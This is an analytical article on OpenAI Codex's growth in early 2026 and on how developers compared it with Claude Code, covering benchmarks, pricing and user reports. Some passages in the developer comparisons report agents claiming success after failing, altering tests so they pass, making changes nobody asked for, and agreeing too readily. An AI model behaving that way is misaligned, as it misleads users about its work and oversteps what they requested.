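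The high case is unlikely. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026), published on 4 March and updated the next day, reported that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users. If Codex had started with a full million weekly users and grown by 60% in a week, it would have reached 1.6 million by 9 February and then barely grown for more than three weeks. The middle case allows a further rise of about 20%, which seems more natural after a busy launch.

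Thibault Sottiaux, who led Codex at OpenAI, later said that it had fewer than a million weekly users in February and 5 million in early June, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. This seems to contradict the claim of a million on 5 February. The simplest explanation is that Sottiaux meant the level at launch, before the first week's growth. In *Codex chegou a 6 milhões* (2026), the Brazilian developer site iMasters says that weekly users were below a million when OpenAI released the app. If Sottiaux meant the whole of February, the estimate after 60% growth must be too high, and Codex must have gone from under a million to 1.6 million within days of the month's end.

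虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) goes further and puts Codex below a million for the first quarter. That can't hold for the whole quarter, since OpenAI had already reported 1.6 million in early March. The article's starting figure, about 600,000 weekly users at the beginning of 2026, is more useful because it falls within the range of 550,000 to 700,000 for 1 January that Latent Space's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) attributed to Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive. Growth from that range to 0.83 million by 2 February would have been about 19% to 51% in a month. That is fast, but OpenAI was claiming at the time that overall usage had doubled since mid-December.

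Kahn's March report probably measured Codex's growth from the wrong date. Kahn wrote that the 1.6 million weekly users had "more than tripled with the release of the new model", meaning since 5 February. Codex would then have had fewer than about 530,000 weekly users that day, and its 5 million in June would have been more than nine times as many. OpenAI is unlikely to have described that as "more than 6x". LatestLY, reporting Altman's own post, and Fast Company Middle East both measured the tripling from the start of the year, which is probably what OpenAI meant. Codex would then have had roughly 530,000 weekly users on 1 January, close to the bottom of Simo's range.

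The estimate depends most on what OpenAI meant by "since the launch". It assumes that OpenAI measured growth from a count taken just before the app came out. If OpenAI instead used the total at the end of launch week, the 0.83 million already includes that week's 60% growth, so Codex had about 520,000 weekly users before the launch and did not reach a million that week. Codex would also have gained almost no users in January, which is hard to reconcile with usage doubling since December unless existing users were doing much more. It is therefore more likely than not that Codex as a whole had a million weekly users in the first week, but OpenAI's published figures do not confirm it.

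The figures make it very unlikely that the app alone had a million weekly users. Nearly everyone who downloaded it would have had to use it within days, and, in the middle case, about three quarters of Codex's weekly users would have had to be using a Mac-only app. In that case, Codex gained about half a million weekly users in the week that a million people downloaded the app. If all those people had been new to Codex and started using it, weekly users would have risen by 120%, twice the growth Altman reported. So about half of them or more must have already been Codex users or not used the app, unless many existing users stopped using Codex that week. The figures don't show how many belonged to each group.

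## Free access, a new model and advertising as causes of the growth

Codex was growing before the app came out, but much more slowly. By the estimates in the previous section, its weekly users rose by roughly 4% to 9% a week in January. In the first week of February they seem to have risen by about 60%.

At least six things could explain the jump: the app itself, free access for people whose ChatGPT plan had not included Codex, doubled usage limits for subscribers, the GPT-5.3-Codex model, a Super Bowl advertisement, and publicity from OpenClaw, the popular open-source agent that Peter Steinberger built with Codex. OpenAI published nothing that separates their effects, but the dates narrow the possibilities.

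### A crowded week

| Date | What happened | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | OpenClaw spreads online | |
| Monday 2 February | OpenAI releases the app, opens Codex to Free and Go accounts, and doubles paid limits | More than 200,000 downloads on the first day |
| About Wednesday 4 February | Altman attacks Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements | 500,000 downloads |
| Thursday 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex; Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | |
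| Friday 6 February | Altman writes to OpenAI's staff | Codex up about 50% in a week |
| Sunday 8 February | Both companies advertise during the Super Bowl | |
| Monday 9 February | GPT-5.3-Codex starts to reach other companies' coding tools | More than 1 million downloads and "60+%" user growth in the first week, announced that day or the next |

Some of this close timing was deliberate. In Every's *Transcript* of his interview with Dan Shipper, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said the team had known that a very strong model was coming on the Thursday after the app's release.

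OpenAI would have needed a comparison group to separate the causes. It could, for instance, have doubled the limits for only a random half of its subscribers. Windows users were almost such a group by accident. In February they got the free access, the higher limits, the new model and the advertisement, but not the app. If Codex use grew almost as fast among them as among Mac users, the app mattered less than it seemed. OpenAI could presumably check this, but it has not published the comparison.

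About half of the first week's downloads came before the advertisement, and most, perhaps all, of those came before the new model. Altman told staff about the 50% growth one day after the model's release and two days before the advertisement. The early growth must therefore have come mainly from the app, the promotion that accompanied it, or attention that Codex was already getting.

### The app and the launch promotion

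The app added fewer Codex users than it had downloads, because about half or more of the people who downloaded it either already used Codex or never used the app. It could also have increased the number of tokens used, because it made starting a third agent about as easy as starting the first.

Free access probably brought in more new people. Codex had previously required at least the $20 Plus plan, but OpenAI now included it "for a limited time" with Free accounts and with Go, its cheapest paid plan. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in January. Codex gained roughly half a million weekly users in the app's first week, or about one for every 1,600 ChatGPT users, so a tiny response from people without a Plus plan would have been enough to explain the gain. eWeek stated as fact that the free offer had helped increase downloads. That is plausible, but OpenAI did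 not say how many of the new users had Free or Go accounts.

OpenAI also doubled all limits on paid plans for two months to "celebrate the launch of the Codex app", according to a post by Altman quoted in CIOL's *OpenAI raises Codex limits as AI agents move into daily development* (2026). The higher limits applied wherever people used Codex, so nobody had to download the app to benefit. They mattered most to people who had been reaching the old limits, who were already Codex users. The doubling should therefore show up mainly in the number of tokens used.

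Figures from early March fit this. OpenAI told Kahn that the number of tokens Codex processed each week had grown fivefold, while weekly users had more than tripled. If both figures cover the same period, tokens per user rose by up to two thirds. Newcomers on free accounts probably did small jobs, which would mean that established users increased their use by more than the average. Higher limits would produce that increase, but so would an app that encourages people to run several agents at once.

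### The new model and the November question

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) reported that the model was available on the command line, in code editors and on the web as well as in the app, so it could attract users without increasing app downloads. Altman said it needed less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.2-Codex for the same tasks and produced each token more than 25% faster. If so, total token use would rise only if people gave the agent more or bigger jobs.

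The new model is unlikely to explain all of the tripling in weekly users, although Kahn linked the two. Downloads approached or passed 500,000 in the app's first three days, when OpenAI was still recommending the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex for programming, as Nolan reported on launch day.

Andrew Ambrosino, who leads development of the app, believes it would have failed if OpenAI had launched it in November 2025, according to the notes to his interview in Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work*. The obvious difference by the time of the actual launch was the model, since GPT-5.2-Codex did not come out until 18 December. An app for supervising several agents is of little use if each agent goes wrong every few minutes. Sottiaux told Shipper that when Claude Code and the code editor Cursor first appeared, OpenAI's own models were not yet reliable enough for long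 tasks.

Some independent developers also saw a threshold around that time. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, called November 2025 an important point in AI-assisted programming. He quoted Simon Willison, who described models improving gradually until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could handle many harder problems. But Fowler gave most of the credit to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. Many programmers may therefore have been ready to delegate work by February because they had learned to do so with a rival's product.

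Ambrosino's opinion deserves some weight because he could watch colleagues use early versions of the app with older models, which outsiders could not. It also gives much of the credit to the people who trained the models instead of to his own team. Still, he works for the company that made both the app and the models, and nobody can repeat the events of November to test his opinion.

OpenAI also added skills to Codex in December, and Ambrosino told Shipper that pairing them with the app had made it a much richer experience. A November version of the app would have been weaker even with the same model. If Ambrosino is right about the model, the early downloads suggest that December's release was already good enough.

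### The Super Bowl and OpenClaw

OpenAI's 60-second advertisement showed hands sketching, writing, designing and guiding robotic arms. It ended with the line "You Can Just Build Things" and a reference to Codex. *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star of Super Bowl* (Jungco, 2026) put the average price of a 30-second slot at about $8 million, which suggests the airtime cost roughly $16 million.

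Sottiaux described a "giant surge of traffic" and heavy load on OpenAI's systems soon after 4 pm Pacific time, when the advertisement aired. He found it odd that people were watching the game and installing the app at the same time. When Shipper asked about the overall effect, Sottiaux said the company was still measuring it.

The surge came near the end of the app's first week, with only about 18 hours left if Altman counted seven full days from the launch. Downloads averaged roughly 125,000 a day in the second half of the week. If the advertisement had tripled that rate until the week ended, it would have added just under 190,000 downloads, less than a fifth of the million. OpenAI gave no daily totals, so the true number could be higher or lower.

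Some of those viewers probably did not keep using Codex, since most people watching a football game cannot read code. Sottiaux told Shipper that people should "probably be able to read code" to get the most out of the app.

The advertisement included a hidden offer of free Codex merchandise, but it was too small to matter to the app's growth. A line of text on a computer screen hinted at the offer about 45 seconds in, according to Resell Calendar's *OpenAI Hid Secret Codex Merch Codes in Their Super Bowl Ad*. OpenAI's *You Can Just Build Things Promotion Terms* limited the giveaway to 1,000 kits.

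Outside measurements from that week cover the companies' chatbots, not the Codex app. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* cited BNP Paribas data showing that Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game and ChatGPT's by 2.7%. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) estimated that Claude's downloads in the week of the game were 211% higher than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's were 2% lower. Appfigures credited the advertisements, but the release of Opus 4.6 and anything else Anthropic did in those weeks could also have contributed.

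Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to sell advertising inside ChatGPT. They had titles such as "Betrayal" and ended with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In the post that contained the 500,000 figure, Altman called them funny but "clearly dishonest". He added that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*), while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who could not pay.

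Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's advertisements fell short of his own standards of honesty, but he thought Altman's reply was worse. He pointed out that Claude was available for $20 a month, a price that people who aren't rich can afford, and he saw no basis for Altman's description of Anthropic as "authoritarian". The quarrel brought both companies attention in the days before the game, which makes the advertisement's effect even harder to isolate.

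Mowshowitz also accused OpenAI of trying to win over programmers by announcing it had already done so. He cited a post whose author said nearly all the best engineers they knew were switching from Claude to Codex. Altman shared the post and said he was pleasantly surprised to see Codex winning so quickly. Mowshowitz found that the replies to the original post did not support its claim. Such claims can still bring in users, since a developer who believes everyone is switching has a reason to try Codex.

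OpenClaw was already popular when the app appeared, so it can't explain why growth sped up that week, though it may have made developers more curious about Codex. But Steinberger recommended running it on Claude Opus, so developers impressed by OpenClaw could just as easily have gone to Anthropic. OpenAI had hired Steinberger by early March. No published figure connects OpenClaw with new Codex users.

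### What subscribers got for their money

Most people paid for Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, which included a certain amount of agent work. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* gives these terms for May 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was still available beside newer models:

| Plan | Price per month | Messages per five hours with GPT-5.3-Codex on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None listed |
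| Go | $8 | None listed |
| Plus | $20 | 30 to 150 |
| Pro, cheaper version | $100 | 150 to 750, doubled until 31 May |
| Pro, dearer version | $200 | 600 to 3,000 |

The cheaper Pro plan did not exist in February, so a Plus subscriber who needed more usage had to pay ten times as much or buy credits. The ranges are wide because one message can ask for a one-line fix or for an hour of work on a large project. OpenAI could apply a weekly limit on top of the five-hour one. The owner of the online shop would use up the allowance about three times as fast with three agents working at once as with one.

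Credits let a Plus or Pro subscriber continue after reaching a limit. Cohen (2026) wrote in *Beyond rate limits* that OpenAI's system uses the plan's allowance first and then moves on to purchased credits without interrupting the work. In May, a message to GPT-5.3-Codex on the user's computer cost about 5 credits and a cloud task about 25. People could also switch to a smaller model, or pay OpenAI's ordinary developer rates for extra work.

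Eleven days after OpenAI doubled the limits, Cohen, an engineer at the company, wrote that it could not simply raise everyone's limits because it would run out of computing capacity. This constraint helps explain why the offer was temporary.

Several users quoted by Mowshowitz found the allowances generous. Jan Slominski compared the $20 Plus plan with Anthropic's $100 Max plan. Petr Baudis could not use up a subscription without running several agents in parallel and called it "insane value". Christopher Ehrlich spent four days converting the 1989 game SimCity to run in a browser and did not reach the limits of the $200 plan. Another user called the limits and prices "shockingly better" than Claude's. That user suspected Claude might stay ahead in revenue even if Codex overtook it in use, because Anthropic's tight limits pushed people onto its $200 plan.

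These users were comparing a temporary offer with Anthropic's normal terms, and none mentioned the promotion in the comments Mowshowitz quoted. The new model also used fewer tokens per task, which made the allowance last longer. According to its May price list, OpenAI charged business customers the same number of credits per token for GPT-5.3-Codex as for GPT-5.2. If the subscription limits worked similarly, doubling the allowance and halving the tokens per task let a subscriber do about four times as much as at the start of the month. The effects of price and model are therefore hard to separate even for one person.

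### When the promotion ended

The doubled limits expired on 2 April. On the same day, OpenAI began charging business customers by the token instead of by the message, so users whose allowance suddenly ran short could not easily tell why.

In *Codex CLI 3 Million Users* (2026), Daniel Vaughan, who runs a website about Codex, collected complaints from Plus subscribers. He reported that some reached the five-hour limit after two short sessions and that single prompts could use 7% of a week's allowance. In *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a Plus subscriber who had started in late February or early March described using up the weekly limit in two days. Anyone who joined then had only known the doubled limits, so the normal ones felt like a cut.

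Business customers had a separate problem. One reported in the same forum thread that sending only "hello" in an empty project could use up to 5% of the five-hour allowance. Work that used half of a Plus account's allowance over five hours used up the Business allowance in about ten minutes. After an app update, the Business allowance lasted one and a half to two hours at the same pace, so a fault, rather than the new terms, seems to have caused at least part of the problem. Users in the thread noted that OpenAI had not announced a fix.

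One person in the thread accused OpenAI of having "baited people to gain momentum against Claude code" and then withdrawn what had attracted them, and another said it was time to move to Claude Code. A thread about limits attracts people who have reached them, but one Plus subscriber there was sending about 60 prompts a day and had reached each limit only once. OpenAI reset everyone's limits on 8 April to mark a new user milestone, though Vaughan interpreted the reset as damage control. Codex's weekly users continued to rise through the spring, so new users outnumbered any who left.

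OpenAI continued to offer some of the extra usage to customers who paid more, but not to Plus subscribers. On 9 April it introduced the $100 Pro plan with five times the Codex usage of Plus, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI launches $100/month ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy Codex users* (2026), and doubled that to ten times until 31 May. The $200 plan permanently kept the benefit of the February promotion, at 20 times the Plus allowance.

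Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Codex CLI After the Pro Boost* that when the second offer ended, subscribers to the $100 plan had "half the effective headroom" for the same price. He said the boost had lasted three months, but the plan was less than eight weeks old.

In February, Altman promised to keep Codex open to Free and Go accounts after the promotion but warned that "we may have to reduce limits there". Both plans still included Codex in May. OpenAI recommended the Free plan for "quick coding tasks" in its price list but did not state a message limit, so it is unclear whether the company had reduced it.

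On 2 April, OpenAI introduced Codex-only seats for companies, with no monthly fee or usage limits and billing by the token. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) presented them as a way for small groups to try Codex before committing. OpenAI stopped offering new seats of this kind to Business customers on 24 June.

Anthropic then made a similar offer. From 13 May to 31 August, it raised the weekly Claude Code limits on most of its paid plans but left the five-hour limit unchanged (Anthropic, 2026).

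## Codex and Claude Code compared by developers

Free access and higher limits could persuade developers to try Codex, but whether they kept using it depended on how it compared with Claude Code. Most early comparisons set GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex against Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic released these models on 5 February 2026 and have since replaced both. Reviewers mostly found the two close in ability but different in style, with Codex more dependable on precisely described tasks and Claude better at planning and interpreting vague requests.

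### The February benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can mark. Three of them cover the work that both companies were advertising:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Finish 89 jobs by typing commands | 77.3% | 65.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard | 64.7% | 72.7% |
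| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix bugs and add features in real software projects | 56.8% | 53.4% |

OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex scores when it announced the model. The three Claude scores are Anthropic's own, and the first two come from its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on Opus 4.6. Each company tested its own model under its own conditions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

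In one Terminal-Bench task, described in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the agent must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The program must be smaller than 150 MB and correctly classify at least 62% of reviews the agent has not seen. An agent gets credit for a task only if its result passes every check, so a program with 61% accuracy fails.

OpenAI's 12-point lead on this benchmark is partly due to the harness. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2, a simple harness that works with any model, while OpenAI did not name its harness. Both companies used their highest reasoning settings. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved 57.5% of the tasks in Terminus 2 and 64.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. OpenAI had reported 64.0% for that model, so OpenAI probably used Codex CLI or a similar harness.

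Vals AI, which tests AI models, ran both new models in Terminus 2. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64%, or 57 of the 89 tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 58%, or 52 tasks. Even this five-task gap may overstate the difference, because OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.4, did no better than Opus 4.6 on the same list. The models differed more in time and cost. GPT-5.3-Codex took about eight and a half minutes and cost $0.35 per task, while Opus 4.6 took 15 minutes and cost $1.14.

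Opus 4.6 scored much higher in some harnesses than in others. TechInformed reported that it scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Codesota's copy of that leaderboard, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, lists it at 75.3% in the Capy harness and GPT-5.3-Codex at 75.1% in one harness and 78.4% in another.

The test equipment and the tasks added further uncertainty. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that changing only the computing resources available to the agent moved Terminal-Bench scores by 6 percentage points. In May, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. One had asked for a PostgreSQL database query, but its checks expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

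Of the combinations the team retested, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most from the repairs, improving by 12.1%. Some faults came from outside software that changed after the benchmark appeared, so some may not have existed in February. OpenAI's lead was probably real, but considerably smaller than 12 points.

OSWorld-Verified tests general computer use. The model looks at the screen of a Linux machine and uses the mouse and keyboard to edit documents, browse the web or manage files. In its report, Anthropic at first wrote only "OSWorld", but a correction the next day showed that both companies had used the same version.

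Opus 4.6 roughly matched the human score of about 72% that OpenAI cited. GPT-5.3-Codex scored far above GPT-5.2-Codex (38.2%) but slightly below Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.5 (66.3%). These results matter more to someone who wants an agent for office work than to a programmer whose agent mostly edits files and runs commands.

SWE-Bench Pro is the closest of the three to ordinary programming. Its public set contains 731 tasks, each requiring the agent to make new tests pass without breaking old ones. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale Labs runs the benchmark and publishes its own scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also tested Opus 4.6 and describes the test in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

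| Who ran the test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own company | 56.4% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| Scale Labs | 41.0% | Not listed | 51.9% |
| CAIS | Not listed | Not listed | 56.7% |

Scale Labs' score for GPT-5.2-Codex is 15 points lower than OpenAI's. That gap is far larger than the 0.4-point improvement from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own tests. CAIS's score for Opus 4.6 is almost identical to OpenAI's score for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they probably used different harnesses. CAIS ran Opus in Terminus 2 and found that GPT models consistently did better in Codex CLI. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 54.7% in Codex CLI and 50.5% in Terminus 2.

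CAIS also prevented agents from copying the real fix from a project's recorded history or GitHub. Without this protection, test scores may partly reflect searching. Zvi Mowshowitz rightly concluded that it was unclear whether Codex was ahead of Opus on SWE-Bench Pro.

*SWE ATLAS*, another Scale Labs benchmark, measures how well models answer questions about how a codebase works. It tested each model in its own company's harness, the way most developers used them. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 and Codex with GPT-5.3 scored 32.6, which is effectively a tie.

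### Every's side-by-side test

Every's staff tried GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 before their release. On release day, *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6* (Shipper, 2026) combined their impressions with results from a small benchmark. Kieran Klaassen had written four tasks of increasing difficulty: a landing page, a 3D island, a dashboard for company earnings and a complete online shop. Each agent received one fairly detailed request per task, then planned, programmed and reviewed its own work without further help. Each model ran in its own company's harness, with a plugin made by Every.

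Opus 4.6 scored 9.25 out of 10 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 7.5. Both did well on the landing page. Opus built all 11 features the shop needed, whereas Codex produced an attractive shop with no checkout.

The test had only four tasks, so that failure could explain the whole result. If the overall score is a plain average of four marks out of 10, losing seven marks on the shop alone would produce the gap. Leaving the agents without help also favoured Opus, which did better with loosely described goals. Shipper conceded that the scores might reveal "as much about task design as model capability". Klaassen was a devoted Claude Code user, which may have influenced the tasks he chose.

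Work on Every's own products gave mixed results. Opus stunned Naveen Naidu, who runs Monologue, by building a feature for the app's iPhone version that the team had been working on off and on for two months. But when he gave both models a large redesign of an iPhone app, Codex finished it without build errors and Opus could not complete it.

Shipper thought Opus did better work at its best, but its results varied more. It sometimes reported success after failing, or made changes nobody had requested. Codex was faster and steadier and avoided careless mistakes. He saw no clear winner and thought the two models were becoming more alike, since Opus had gained some of Codex's precision and Codex had gained some of Opus's speed and warmth.

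*GPT-5.3 Codex*, a companion review by Shipper and Parrott (2026), recorded how four people at Every planned to work from then on. Naidu, who already preferred Codex, stayed with it. Klaassen kept Claude as his main tool and added Codex for research, reviews and long feature builds. Andrey Galko noticed no difference from earlier Codex models that stood out and called the new one "a solid upgrade, not a revelation."

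Shipper's habits changed the most. He had saved Codex for very hard tasks and code reviews, but now used it daily for serious work on large projects. He kept Opus for "vibe coding", or describing the software you want and leaving the code to the agent. Even so, nobody in the group gave up one tool for the other, and the two people with the strongest preferences kept those preferences.

### What Mowshowitz's readers reported

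Mowshowitz's review, published later in February, drew on a wider group. He relies heavily on short public posts and asks his readers for more, as in March, when he invited reactions to GPT-5.4 in his comments section and in a Twitter thread. The February review quotes about 26 people and organisations under positive reactions and six under negative ones. These counts don't reliably measure overall opinion, because people chose whether to post, he chose which posts to quote, and several of those he counted as positive had serious complaints.

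Developers most often praised Codex for writing correct code. Austin Wallace called it "Better at correct code than opus", and another user said almost the same. Thomas Ahle reported that Claude had been stuck for hours on a problem it had created and that Codex fixed it in 10 minutes. Jordan Bryan had a similar experience with a small app that Opus could not get running.

Stories like these favor the second tool. Developers usually try another agent after the first has failed, so the second gets credit for solving problems the first could not. Someone who started in Codex and got stuck might have credited Claude Code instead.

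Many users praised Codex's speed. One had considered Codex and Claude Code a toss-up because Codex was a little smarter but slower, and now called Codex the clear winner. Cameron, however, found Codex a little slow but very good at code reviews, and Daniel Plant liked it but could never predict how long a task would take.

Mowshowitz was most excited by a report from Tobias Lins, who said that Codex pointed out design flaws and would not start building until he gave a solid reason for his approach. Lins said Opus built whatever he asked for. A user called deepfates found almost the reverse when he sent both models the same opening messages about a problem he had been puzzling over all week. He found Codex good with its tools but "Too eager to agree with me", apparently so that it could start building, and said it missed the larger picture. Opus objected at the right moments and kept track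 of the whole problem.

Developers also disagreed about how well Codex handled unclear instructions. Matt Shumer wrote that when he left out details, Codex made assumptions very close to his own, and that some runs stayed on track for more than eight hours. The user eternalist went back to GPT-5.2 for any task likely to be ambiguous. Another user, lennx, complained that Codex took requests too literally, but added that this could be useful.

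Several people said Codex took shortcuts. Petr Baudis blamed this on laziness, and David Manheim also found Codex somewhat lazier than Opus, though it used far fewer tokens. Christopher Ehrlich, who converted SimCity to run in a browser, warned that Codex, like other models, would still claim to have finished when it had not, or change a test to make it pass.

Ehrlich's remedy was property-based testing. He had the agent write a bridge to the original game's code, feed the same arbitrary inputs to the old and new versions, and keep working until the results always matched. This works well for a conversion because the original program supplies the right answers, but a new feature for an online shop, for example, has no original to compare it with.

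The last common complaint was about Codex's communication style. One user, JB, could not stand it and preferred the more expensive Opus. Loweren, who is not a software engineer, found it less dry and curt than in earlier versions but constantly had to ask for simpler explanations. Someone who spends hours a day reading an agent's messages may reasonably choose the one they find easier to read.

Some posts compared Codex with Opus 4.5, released in November, rather than the newer Opus 4.6. Shumer, one of the most enthusiastic reviewers, made this comparison. So did Jan Slominski, who judged Codex's code to be on a par with Opus 4.5's and had not yet tried Opus 4.6. Their posts support the view that Codex had caught up with Opus 4.5, which is a weaker claim than that it had caught up with Opus 4.6.

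Users also could not easily tell a model's faults from those of its harness. lennx found Codex less capable than Claude at running servers and searching the web. Codex disabled network access by default, which may have caused part of the trouble, and enabling it might have helped more than switching models.

The developers' habits and tasks also differed. Sauers, one of Mowshowitz's contributors, thought Opus tried to understand a system's structure and then change it, whereas Codex worked within the structure it found. If so, someone designing a new program and someone fixing an old one could reasonably prefer different tools. A reader suggested in the comments that opinions might also differ by chance, since the same model can do well one day and badly the next, or because a model suits some users' personalities better than others.

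*Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar view based on a few days of use. The writer gave Codex a small edge in finding and fixing bugs but admitted that this was based largely on other people's reports. He preferred Claude for everyday work. He could trust Claude to understand routine requests, such as tidying a branch and submitting it for review, but felt he had to "babysit" Codex with more detailed instructions. Codex might skip files or put things in odd places.

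Both models sometimes skipped an instruction when he queued several. He would recommend Claude to anyone with little software experience, and he said he had barely looked at the benchmark scores. Like other reviewers, he relied on other people's reports, so the repeated claim that Codex was better at hard bugs did not come from independent tests each time.

Mowshowitz concluded that the two were competitive for programming with agents, while Opus 4.6 was clearly better for most other purposes. He advised serious users to try both, but thought people who had already spent a lot of time learning one could reasonably stay with it. He said he was "not a sufficiently ambitious or skilled coder" to judge professional work himself and had to rely on conflicting reports. His cautious conclusion was right on this evidence, because the posts show what can go wrong with each tool but not how often.

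### Planning with Claude and building with Codex

Many developers used both. Wallace described a routine in which Claude writes the first plan, Codex criticises and improves it and then writes the code, and Claude checks and polishes the result. He had found Claude's plans much more detailed and Codex's code more often correct.

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to offer new customers a discount code for 10% off their first order. The owner opens Claude Code in the project's folder and asks only for a plan. Claude proposes adding a box for the discount code at the checkout, taking 10% off the total, recording who has used the offer, and testing each part. The owner saves the plan as a text file in the project, where both agents can read it.

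The owner then opens the folder in Codex and asks it to check the plan for mistakes before changing anything. Codex points out that the plan does not specify whether the $50 minimum for free delivery applies before or after the discount. A $52 order, for example, costs $46.80 after the discount. Neither agent can know the answer, because it is a business decision. The owner chooses the price before the discount, and Codex adds this to the plan, writes the code and runs the tests.

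Finally, the owner starts a new Claude session and asks it to compare the diff with the plan. A new session helps because Claude reads the code without the earlier conversation in its prompt. Claude finds that the shop checks whether a customer has already used the offer when the customer types the code, but not when the customer pays. A customer could enter the code in two browser tabs and get the discount twice. Claude adds the missing check and a test for it, and the owner reads the final diff.

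Both catches are plausible, but Claude might have noticed the delivery rule by itself, and either agent might have missed the problem with two tabs. No one in Mowshowitz's review compared this routine with the simpler one of having a fresh session of the same model check the work. Some of the benefit surely comes from having any second check. A different model may help further because it is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, but these anecdotes do not show how much.

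Developers also disagreed about which tool to use for which task. Wallace used Claude to review finished work, while Klaassen used Codex. Both preferred Claude for planning. Deepfates found that Codex missed the larger picture but thought it might be better at carrying out a finished plan. Some developers let Claude Code call Codex directly, so that the two could exchange arguments about a change before a person looked at it.

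Using both tools also means maintaining two setups. In *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* in March, Mowshowitz quoted a user called corsaren, who felt the need to use Codex but was "already drowning in maintaining my tooling" for Claude Code. That tooling consisted of skills, custom command-line programs and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in an agent's work. As a non-technical user, corsaren also felt locked in to Claude Code.

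The shop's owner has a skill that requires every agent to count money in cents. If the owner later adds a rule about discounts to Claude's copy and forgets to add it to Codex's, the two agents will follow different rules on the same project. Danielle Fong, another user Mowshowitz quoted, wanted a dual mode that would transfer every workflow between the tools and test it.

Mowshowitz saw a related drawback in OpenAI training Codex with its own harness. This probably makes the combination work better in the short term, but it makes mixing parts from different companies harder. He nevertheless became more positive about using two models. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, he wrote that putting his harder questions to both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had been quite useful, which he had not found with GPT-5.2. Asking two models a question is much less work than maintaining two programming setups,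 though, so this doesn't settle whether the second subscription is worthwhile for a developer.

### The claims that engineers were switching

Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism was of OpenAI's promotion of Codex. One of his examples was the post by Craig Weiss, which Altman had shared, about the best engineers switching from Claude.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI could fairly advertise what Codex did well, ignore its competitors and keep quiet about its weaknesses. But he was angry about what he called "inception", trying to make something true by acting as if everyone already believed it. He described the tactic as "poisonous of the epistemic environment". By his account, Codex clearly had a minority of the market, and most people thought it competitive but not the best.

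Weiss's claim could have been true of the engineers he knew, but it was impossible to check because he did not name them or explain what he meant by switching. OpenAI later collected posts from satisfied users, including one whose company had moved 90% of its hard coding work to Codex and who thought Opus had been getting worse. That claim is clearer and describes a real change, but a company choosing testimonials for its own website will naturally leave out customers who moved the other way.

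Evidence from people with no product to promote points to a slower change. The research firm SemiAnalysis kept Opus as its everyday tool for about six months from November 2025. It wrote in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that OpenAI's coding models had not been world class by most measures in that period. It began using an OpenAI model in its daily work only with GPT-5.5. Like Weiss, SemiAnalysis is a single source, but it was describing its own work rather than that of unnamed acquaintances.

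The people at Every and many of those Mowshowitz quoted were adding Codex to the tools they already used. To OpenAI, this could look like switching, because each of them became a new or more active Codex user. Anthropic might have lost some of their usage without losing any customers. Codex could therefore grow very quickly in February without Claude Code shrinking.

### The models that replaced them

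By June, the leading models were scoring so high on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that Vals AI stopped running it on new releases. GPT-5.5 had scored 73% in Terminus 2 and Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 70%. On the harder version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team measured GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%, a difference of less than one task out of 74.

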